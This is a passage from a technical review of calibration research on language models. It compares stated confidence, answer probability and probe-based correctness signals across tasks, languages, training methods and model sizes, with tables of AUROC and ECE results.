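| GPT-o3 | 81.5% | 82.7% | 75.6% |

All four models were least confident on the reading questions. The gap there was 7 to 12 points lower than on the logic problems. A rule with a slope of 0.3 would produce a difference of less than 2 points, so difficulty doesn't explain everything. Most of the difference is common to all four models, so it seems to come from the task. Models may be less confident on the reading questions because several readings of a passage can seem partly right, while a logic problem has one answer that they can prove.

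The table also supports the idea that a model's level of confidence is shared across tasks. GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy on these three sets and on BoolQ, but GPT-o3's confidence was 13 to 17 points lower on all four, which cover trivia, logic and reading. The gap disappeared on LifeEval, where the two models stated 54% and 53%, perhaps because both could work out the chance from population statistics.

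Tasks of the same kind come closer to following a single rule. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert levels. When asked for its confidence in the ordinary way, Llama-3-70B had an ECE that ranged from 0.01 on college biology to 0.51 on expert chemistry. We can compare pairs of subjects on which a model was about equally accurate.

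| Model | College or high school physics: accuracy, ECE | Expert biology: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | College: 53%, 0.33 | 54%, 0.30 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High school: 49%, 0.41 | 47%, 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | College: 67%, 0.25 | 69%, 0.20 |

The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy therefore seems to explain most of the variation in calibration on these science questions, even across subjects and levels of education.

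Xu and colleagues also tried to make confidence respond better to difficulty. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. For GPT-4o, this lowered ECE on expert chemistry from 0.49 to 0.16, and its confidence followed difficulty more closely. For Llama-3-70B, it reduced overconfidence on hard subjects but raised ECE on college biology from 0.01 to 0.17. Lowering confidence on every task can therefore worsen calibration on easy ones.

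### When equally hard tasks affect models differently

The last term in the equation, the part specific to one model on one task, shows up in *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). As the hard-easy effect predicts, the models were much better calibrated on the medical questions, where they were right 75–92% of the time, than on the factual ones, where they were right 9–33% of the time.

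Several models did about equally badly on SimpleQA and AIME. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE estimates its mean confidence.

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy, ECE | Implied confidence | AIME: accuracy, ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19%, 0.68 | 88% | 8%, 0.53 | 61% |
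| Mistral Small | 11%, 0.83 | 94% | 5%, 0.63 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9%, 0.84 | 93% | 12%, 0.81 | 93% |
| Phi-4 | 9%, 0.84 | 93% | 15%, 0.85 | 100% |

Llama and Mistral Small were far more cautious on mathematics than on factual questions, while GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 were not. The small differences in accuracy can't explain this under a rule like the one above. AIME has only 60 problems, so Llama's ECE there has a margin of error of about 12 points, but its confidence dropped by about twice that. This split between the models is better evidence of a model-specific profile than the results on the reading questions, where all the models were cautious.

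Wu and colleagues designed their own score, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), to measure whether confidence is useful for deciding when to answer. A user with threshold t accepts an answer if its confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t / (1 − t), and declining earns nothing. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 90%. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives an answer with confidence s a score of

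s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and ECE, but their average scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama more often assigned close to 100% confidence to wrong answers. Two models with equal accuracy and ECE can therefore pose different risks to a user.

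How a model is asked for its confidence also affects the results. When the researchers asked for three possible answers with a probability for each, Llama's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. A profile measured with one prompt may therefore partly reflect how the model reacts to that prompt.

A stronger test would use many models and choose questions so that each model is equally accurate on every task. Researchers should choose these questions using results from a separate run, because selecting questions that a model happened to get wrong in the analyzed run would artificially lower its accuracy and make it look overconfident.

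### Whether stated confidence follows answer probability

A pattern in stated confidence might not hold for answer probability. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answers. On two other tasks with free-text answers, they compared stated confidence with how much sampled answers varied in meaning.

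On the tasks with fixed answers, the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability across questions averaged only 0.135, partly because instruction-tuned models often gave high values on both measures, which leaves little variation to correlate. Results for one measure therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other, but with so little variation, the low correlation doesn't prove that the two come from separate processes.

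The researchers also asked whether the two agree better on easy tasks. They adjusted accuracy for guessing, since 50% is no achievement on a yes-or-no task:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of options. Agreement tended to be higher on easier tasks, but the slope of 0.36 had a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.56. One task, Ruin Names, went strongly against the trend. It asks for the funniest edit of a name, and the models did poorly on it although their two kinds of confidence agreed well. Without it, the slope was 1.07 and statistically significant, but eight tasks are too few to justify dropping the one that doesn't fit.

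Stated confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. It rose when the prompt contained praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks, and it matched answer probability less closely.

### How informative confidence is in different subjects

Difficulty might also explain why confidence separates right from wrong answers better in some subjects than in others, which matters for a shared signal. In the study of four small open models discussed earlier, Cacioli measured the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that answer probability removes:

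share removed = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) / uncertainty before

We measure uncertainty about whether an answer is right as entropy, in bits. If a model is right half the time, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose 80% of the answers in its more confident half are right, and 20% in its less confident half. The uncertainty within each half is then 0.72 bits, so knowing the model's confidence removes 28% of the uncertainty. The table shows this percentage for trivia questions in six subjects.

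| Subject | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Base | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

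Confidence carried some information in every subject, as a shared signal would, and the subjects ranked in a similar order in all four models. The amount of information varied much more between subjects for Gemma than for the pretrained Llama model.

These values come from a corrected version of the study. The original grading program missed many right answers inside longer sentences, which made wordy models look less accurate. Before the correction, more accurate models seemed to have less informative confidence. In the corrected results, this relation was weaker on the trivia questions and absent on a second dataset.

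*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a larger study of stated confidence, gives clearer evidence on difficulty. It tested 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions from six broad areas. Average AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). The applied questions were also the hardest, with an average accuracy of 83%, so greater difficulty did not make confidence less informative. Within models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across areas was close to zero.

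The ranking of areas is an average over many models, and profiles of single models were unreliable. When Cacioli split the questions randomly in two, a model's pattern across the six areas in one half typically correlated at only 0.16 with its pattern in the other. The typical model made only about 20 errors per area, too few to measure its strengths and weaknesses. Overall AUROC was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across models.

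Changes in difficulty can still mislead researchers who compare model generations. AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence, but was hardly less confident on those it still got wrong. Its AUROC rose mainly because it made fewer confident errors. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 was 8 points less confident than Opus 4.1 on the questions both got wrong, a real improvement in recognizing errors.

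Even a model's overall ability to recognize its errors may depend on the test. Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a test on which they could keep or withdraw each answer and bet on it. Their AUROC on that test had a rank correlation of 0.00 with their AUROC for stated confidence on MMLU. The two tests differed in both their questions and how models expressed confidence, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

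## Whether a learned sense of being right carries over to new tasks

A model's internal activity may predict whether its answer is right better than its stated confidence does, so tests of stated confidence can't settle whether the same signal of correctness exists across tasks. To look for such a signal, some researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activity during one task and apply it to another. Others train the model to state its confidence, then test it on tasks outside the training data. In both kinds of experiment, the training usually helps on similar tasks and helps less, or not at all, on very different ones.

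### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, its activity at every token is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To train a probe, researchers collect answers with known marks and record the activity h at the last token of each answer. They then find a weight for each number, together called w, and a constant b, so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

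is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. The term w · h is the sum of the numbers after multiplying each by its weight. In a transfer test, w and b stay fixed.

A probe can fail on a new task even if the model's activity there contains a good cue to whether an answer is right. Suppose the activity is just two numbers. For right answers, only the first number is higher in trivia, and only the second number is higher in arithmetic. A probe trained on trivia uses only the first number, so its AUROC on arithmetic is about 0.5, although a probe trained on arithmetic would do well. If right answers have a lower first number on a third task, the trivia probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, and its AUROC is below 0.5.

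### From common misconceptions to ordinary questions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers supplied. Because the models processed these answers but did not write them, the probes learned to separate true answers from false ones, which is a little different from predicting whether a model's own answer is right.

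On new TruthfulQA questions, the probes had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97. A much simpler rule did about as well. It averages the activity for right answers and for wrong answers separately, then checks which average a new answer's activity is closer to.

The researchers tested transfer on eight of the models with three other sets: SciQ (science trivia), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and FEVER (claims to check against facts). They compared a probe trained only on TruthfulQA with one trained on several sets, excluding whichever set they were testing. The table shows AUROC for a version of the probe that uses only five dimensions of the activity.

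| Model | TruthfulQA probe on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on the other sets | Probe trained on several sets, tested on a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
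| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was close to useless elsewhere for most models. The other datasets did have a usable signal, since probes trained on each one separately reached an AUROC of up to 0.89 on CommonsenseQA and 0.96 on SciQ. The clearest case is HaluEval, where the model has to judge answers that may be false. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 there, but a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Cho and colleagues left HaluEval, the hardest case, out of the averages in the table because its format is so different.

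Training the probe on several sets improved its results on all five larger models, which suggests that their activity includes a cue common to these tasks. But the joint probe learned from more sets, and some of them were more like the test set than TruthfulQA is, so either difference could explain the improvement. For example, a probe tested on CommonsenseQA had learned from SciQ, another set of ordinary questions. Joint training barely helped on the GPT-2 models. These are smaller than the others and are also the only ones without instruction tuning, so we can't tell which difference matters.

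TruthfulQA is also an unusual dataset to start from. When the researchers asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true and used the probability of "true" as its confidence, AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. This method needs no training, so Qwen2-7B already has a cue that works on three sets of ordinary questions. The cue fails where the model gives a high probability to a common misconception.

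Adding the TruthfulQA direction to Qwen2-7B's activity lowered its error rate on new TruthfulQA questions from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The researchers did not test whether the TruthfulQA direction changes error rates on other question sets.

### A probe that transfers in one direction only

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between two very different tasks. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and judged whether one sentence in a pair from MNLI follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. They trained probes on the model's activity at the line break right after the answer to predict whether it would reply yes or no.

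| Probe trained on | AUROC on MNLI | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.868 | 0.934 |
| TriviaQA | 0.587 | 0.986 |

The MNLI probe worked very well on TriviaQA, even better than on MNLI, while the TriviaQA probe did little better than chance on MNLI. The researchers think the MNLI probe relied on a general feature of how the model evaluates answers, and the TriviaQA probe on features specific to trivia. This is plausible if trivia questions offer several cues that predict the model's verdict, such as how familiar a name is. A probe trained on trivia questions can use cues that don't exist in MNLI, while one trained on MNLI has fewer to choose from and may have to use one that both tasks share.

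But the probes predicted the model's verdict on its own answers, which is often wrong. On TriviaQA, Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and about two thirds of its wrong ones. The MNLI test included only pairs for which "neither" was the right label, because the model rarely changed its answer on the others. On these pairs, it approved 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. The 0.934 is therefore evidence of a shared cue for how the model evaluates its answers, but only indirect evidence of one for whether they are right.

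Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a second attempt would correct a wrong answer. Among wrong answers that the model changed, probes trained and tested on the same task had an AUROC of 0.862 for MNLI and 0.614 for TriviaQA, but at most 0.55 when applied to the other task. The ability to detect a wrong answer may be partly general, but the ability to correct it seems to depend on what the model has learned about the particular subject.

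### Between facts, logic and mathematics

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared transfer within and between three domains: factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. The tests used three sets of questions per domain and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In every domain, a probe trained on that domain separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did, so the probe used a cue to correctness that the models didn't fully express.

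The main method trains two predictors. The first is an ordinary probe on the model's activity after it answers. The second, called the distilled predictor, learns to reproduce the first probe's output from the model's activity before it answers. If this works, a developer can estimate confidence without waiting for the answer. Kale compared the distilled predictor with a probe trained directly on the activity before the answer. The table shows average ECE with 500 training examples.

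| Tested on | Direct probe | Distilled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same set | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Another set in the same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Another domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Calibration got worse as the test moved further from the training data. The small advantage of distillation between domains in the table isn't reliable, because it disappeared with 200, 300 or 400 examples. Kale concludes that the predictors don't form a universal representation of confidence.

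An ECE of 0.6 is extremely bad. Kale selected the questions so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right, so a predictor that always gave 50% would have an ECE of at most 0.15. To reach 0.6, the probes must have given many answers a probability near 0 or 1 and usually been wrong. This could happen if a model's activity differs so much between mathematics and trivia that nearly all trivia answers fall on one side of the boundary that the probe learned in mathematics. The probe could still tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. Kale reports only calibration between domains, so the result is strong evidence against a shared correction and weaker evidence against a shared signal.

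### From one language to another

Probes carry over much better when the questions stay the same and only the language changes. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a model's answers in French and applied it to five other languages. The questions came from MKQA, a translated set of short factual questions, and from Global-MMLU with the answer options removed. The table shows the French probe's AUROC for Qwen3-8B beside that of a probe trained in the test language.

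| Language | MKQA, French probe | MKQA, own-language probe | Global-MMLU, French probe | Global-MMLU, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | – | 0.78 | – |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The French probe was well above chance everywhere and nearly as good as a Spanish probe in Spanish. Its performance dropped most in Japanese on MKQA. Across all language pairs, transfer was generally best between related languages with the same script. The most useful activity came from the middle layers, which other research has linked to meanings that languages share.

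Calibration did not follow the same pattern. On Global-MMLU in Russian, the French probe still distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, but it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.42 compared with 0.16 in French. Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration transfers best between languages in which the model is about equally accurate. A difference in accuracy can't be the main reason for the Russian result, because Qwen3-8B was right on 22% of the questions in Russian and 27% in French.

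Part of the signal may come from how hard the questions are. A probe that used only the model's activity before it answered had an AUROC of 0.73 on MKQA in French, so that activity already showed which questions were hard for the model. If dates are harder than names in every language, a probe that learns this from French will also work in Spanish.

### Mechanisms that act on every task

Some parts of a model could change its confidence on every task at once. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues described "confidence regulation neurons", including a type called entropy neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activity, in varying amounts. At the end, the model multiplies this activity by a large table of weights to score each token. Entropy neurons add patterns that this multiplication almost entirely removes, so they have little direct effect on the scores.

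Entropy neurons affect the scores indirectly, because the model rescales its activity to a standard size before computing them. Suppose the part of the activity that determines the scores has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 7.5 at a right angle to it, which has no direct effect on the scores. The total length is then √(10² + 7.5²), or 12.5. Rescaling this to 10 shrinks every score by a fifth, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1.25. In the planet example, this would lower the probability of Jupiter from 0.64 to 0.57.

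Such a mechanism could produce a shared level of confidence, but it does not by itself indicate whether an answer is right. If it shrinks the scores equally on every question, it leaves the order of the answers almost unchanged, as changing the temperature does. It would carry information about correctness only if it were more active on questions the model gets wrong. To show that this information is shared, researchers would have to find this pattern on several tasks.

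*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) found a distinct phase in the upper layers of several open models that corrects their confidence on MMLU. Results from one benchmark can't show whether the same phase improves calibration on other tasks.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also teach a model to state calibrated confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* describes a way to do this with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question, measured how much they agreed, and checked how often answers at each level of agreement were right. If answers with 80% agreement were right 55% of the time, the model learned to state a confidence of about 55% for them.

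Without the conversion from agreement to accuracy, the trained model separated right from wrong answers equally well, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 higher on average. The signal that separates right from wrong answers therefore came from how consistently the model answers, which developers can measure on any task. The conversion depends on how often consistent answers are right, which can differ from task to task.

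The researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on a mix of expert exam questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested it on TruthfulQA, medical questions (MetaMedQA) and legal questions (LegalBench). Some versions learned to rate their confidence in a single answer, while others learned to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how good the ratings were after each kind of training, with AUROC first and ECE second.

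| Test set | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Training on ratings improved discrimination on all three new sets, by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 on new questions from the training sets. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA.

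Training on comparisons did not improve the model's ratings, nor did training on ratings improve its comparisons. The researchers conclude that the model learns two separate routines instead of two ways to express one signal. But the signal may be the same, with each kind of training teaching the model to express it in only one format. Training on both improved ratings more than training on ratings alone. This doesn't prove that the two tasks came to share a signal, because in Llama 3.1-70B the same combination improved ratings but made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

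### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, developers can include confidence in the reward. A method called RLCR gives a model the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (c − p)²

For any probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p. With a 60% chance of being right, a model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.27 by stating 90%. A formula that rewards honest probabilities is called a proper scoring rule. When c = p, the average reward is p², so the model also earns more by giving answers that are more likely to be right.

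The method has a practical weakness, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in under 5% of their responses. They proved that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it.

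Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model gets practice with low confidence. They train the model to copy the reasoning of right responses only.

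Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight others, most of them about general knowledge or reading.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
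| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

RLCR improved discrimination by 0.10 in mathematics and by 0.04 on the other tasks, so less than half of the gain carried over. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the other tasks but made discrimination worse. On those tasks, the untrained model was about 45% accurate but stated roughly 92% confidence, so training that lowers confidence everywhere will reduce ECE even if the model gets no better at recognizing its errors. A drop in ECE on new tasks is therefore poor evidence that a sense of being right has carried over.

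CalibSFT combined with RLCR did best on every measure in the table. It also raised the correlation between accuracy and mean confidence across the eight other benchmarks (the same measure as r_align) from 0.51 with RLCR alone to 0.73. This suggests that the model became better at stating lower confidence on harder tasks. CalibSFT also improved average discrimination and calibration on the new tasks when combined with four other reinforcement learning methods.

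### Two families of tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) divides tasks into those that mainly require reasoning and those that mainly require finding information in a text and copying it. Training a model to state its confidence carried over to other tasks of the same kind, but it made both calibration and accuracy worse on tasks of the other kind. On reasoning tasks, the training often improved calibration without lowering accuracy, and the models began to check their own work and to adjust the length of their reasoning to their confidence.

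The proposed explanation is that confidence means something different in each family. Suppose a model has to calculate a penalty from a long contract. It might be sure of its arithmetic but unsure that it found the right clause, or the reverse, and a single confidence score can't distinguish the two cases. A model that has learned to state its confidence by checking its reasoning may overlook the possibility that it used the wrong passage.

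The researchers therefore split confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is. With this change, supervised fine-tuning alone restored transfer between the families. A shared signal may be easier to find if researchers don't look for a single number. Each part could work on many tasks, with some tasks depending more on one than the other.

Changing the task doesn't always seem to cause this harm. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, RLCR training on mathematics improved both measures of confidence on tasks that included reading. Accuracy on these tasks fell by 1.4 points, but it fell by 1.5 points when training rewarded only right answers, so the confidence term probably didn't cause the drop.

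### One predictor for many models

Research on shared signals often assumes that a model has special access to whether its own answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2026) tested this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Qwen also answered more of the questions correctly (83.5% against 78.3%).

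To remove this advantage, the researchers hid the answers and asked only whether a model would answer a question correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. Neither model had an advantage, but this is a weak test because a predictor that always expected Llama to be right would have scored about the same.

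The researchers then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of eight models' answers. Its input was the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it, and it learned to predict whether the answer was right. On average, this general predictor's AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of separate predictors for each of the eight models. It also worked on models that were not in its training data, such as Phi-3-mini, where its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

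The general predictor had learned from MMLU, so the researchers also tested it on trivia.

| Predictor, tested on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| Trained on MMLU, then recalibrated on 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The predictor separated right from wrong trivia answers as well as one trained on trivia, though it had the advantage of learning from eight models instead of one. Its calibration did not carry over, but a small amount of labeled data fixed it. This is some of the clearest evidence for a signal that works on more than one task, and it doesn't require access to the answering model's internal activity.

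The predictor seems to rely mostly on knowledge about the world and about which questions are hard. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The wording of a full response also helped. Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence is a skill that carries over between models and doesn't require introspection.

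This doesn't rule out every form of self-knowledge. The predictors worked from text, while a probe can use a model's internal activity from the moment it answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that such activity predicted Gemma's verdicts better than its token probabilities and stated confidence combined. But the extra confidence that models give to their own answers can also make calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), this extra confidence reached 26%, and presenting the answers as a user's improved calibration.

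### How far apart the tasks are

The distance between tasks explains much of the disagreement among these studies.

| What changes | Separating right from wrong | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Language, with the same questions (Kyriakou and colleagues) | Mostly carries over | Varies widely |
| Exam questions to trivia (Xiao and colleagues) | Carries over | Needs a new correction |
| Mathematics to general tasks, with RLCR (Wang and colleagues) | A third of the gain carries over | Better, but still poor |
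| Misconceptions to ordinary questions (Cho and colleagues) | Close to chance for most models | Not tested |
| Facts, logic or mathematics to another of the three (Kale) | Not reported | Fails |

Distance between tasks can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions, and a probe transferred well in only one direction between MNLI and TriviaQA. The cues in the training task also matter. If many of them work only on that task, the probe or model can succeed without learning the general cue. This would explain why training on several datasets helps, since a cue that works on only one of them is then less useful. It may also explain why the predictor trained on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, did so well on trivia.

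Researchers also tend to judge how different two tasks are after seeing the results, when almost any pattern can seem to fit. It would be better to measure the difference in advance, for instance by comparing a model's activity on the two tasks, and then predict how well a probe will transfer. Researchers should report AUROC as well as ECE, because a probe can still rank right answers above wrong ones on a new task even when it is poorly calibrated there.

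## What model size changes

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and several later studies reported the same. If this held for every task, the overconfidence gap would approach zero on all of them as models grew, and so would differ less between tasks. But a lower calibration error doesn't by itself show that a larger model judges its own answers better, because higher accuracy can also lower the error. Accuracy may also rise faster on some tasks than on others, which would make calibration less uniform.

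The benefit of size also depends on the kind of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among samples and found no such improvement in pretrained models that gave short answers. Even models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration error was no smaller in more accurate models. A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. For example, a small model that is right 20% of the time is calibrated if its most common answer makes up about 20% of its samples.

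Among the overconfident models, most of which had gone through post-training, the more accurate ones had lower calibration error. This was mainly because the largest possible error falls as accuracy rises, from 0.40 at 60% accuracy to 0.10 at 90%.

### Accuracy rising towards a fixed confidence

The effect of accuracy on calibration is clearest in stated confidence. In the three model families tested in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Confidence was high at every model size, while accuracy rose towards it with size, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell.

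For the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, adding accuracy to ECE again estimates mean confidence, or at least gives an upper limit on it.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, ARC-Challenge | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.83 |
| 14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.94 |
| 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.86 |
| 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.91 |

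The larger model was more confident on both benchmarks, so its better calibration came from higher accuracy rather than more caution. If the small model had kept its confidence of 0.83 on ARC-Challenge but matched the large model's accuracy of 91.8%, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have shrunk from 0.50 to about 0.09. The same calculation for TruthfulQA gives a gap of about 0.07, smaller than the large model's actual error of 0.129, so the large model's extra confidence made its calibration worse there.

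AUROC is a better test of whether larger models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because it doesn't automatically change with the number of right answers. On ARC-Challenge, it was 0.52 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.66 for the largest. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.48 to 0.63. In the Llama family it hardly changed between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Gemma3-12B reached 0.64 on TruthfulQA but only 0.51 on ARC-Challenge, although it answered 89% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. Confidence can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better in larger models, but it doesn't always do so.

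*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports that, across five models and three sets of questions, accuracy fell as models got smaller, while calibration AUC, a score for the models' confidence, stayed stable. However, the comparison used the best of several confidence methods for each model and dataset, and the best method differed between models. A developer who used one method for every model might see larger differences in calibration AUC between them.

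### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues developed a framework called ACE to compare the calibration of two models as if they were equally accurate. An invented example shows why this can change the result. A large model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. A small model answers 50 correctly, with a confidence of 0.8 on its right answers and 0.6 on its wrong ones. Their Brier scores are

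large model: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17

small model: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.20

The large model has the better score, although its confidence doesn't help to find its wrong answers. One way to remove its advantage in accuracy is to match the models question by question:

1. Sort the questions by which model got them right. Suppose both models are right on 45 and both are wrong on 15, while only the large model is right on 35 and only the small one on 5.
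2. Drop the 40 questions on which the results differ. Both models are right on 45 of the remaining 60, an accuracy of 75%.
3. Calculate both scores again on those 60 questions.

The alternative is to keep all the questions and change how much each outcome counts:

1. Take the small model's accuracy, 50%, as the target.
2. Multiply each of the large model's right answers by 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and each wrong answer by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. The 80 right answers now count as 50, and so do the 20 wrong ones.
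3. Calculate the large model's score with these weights.

| Comparison | Accuracy, large and small | Brier score, large | Brier score, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80%, 50% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Matched questions | 75%, 75% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Reweighted outcomes | 50%, 50% | 0.41 | 0.20 |

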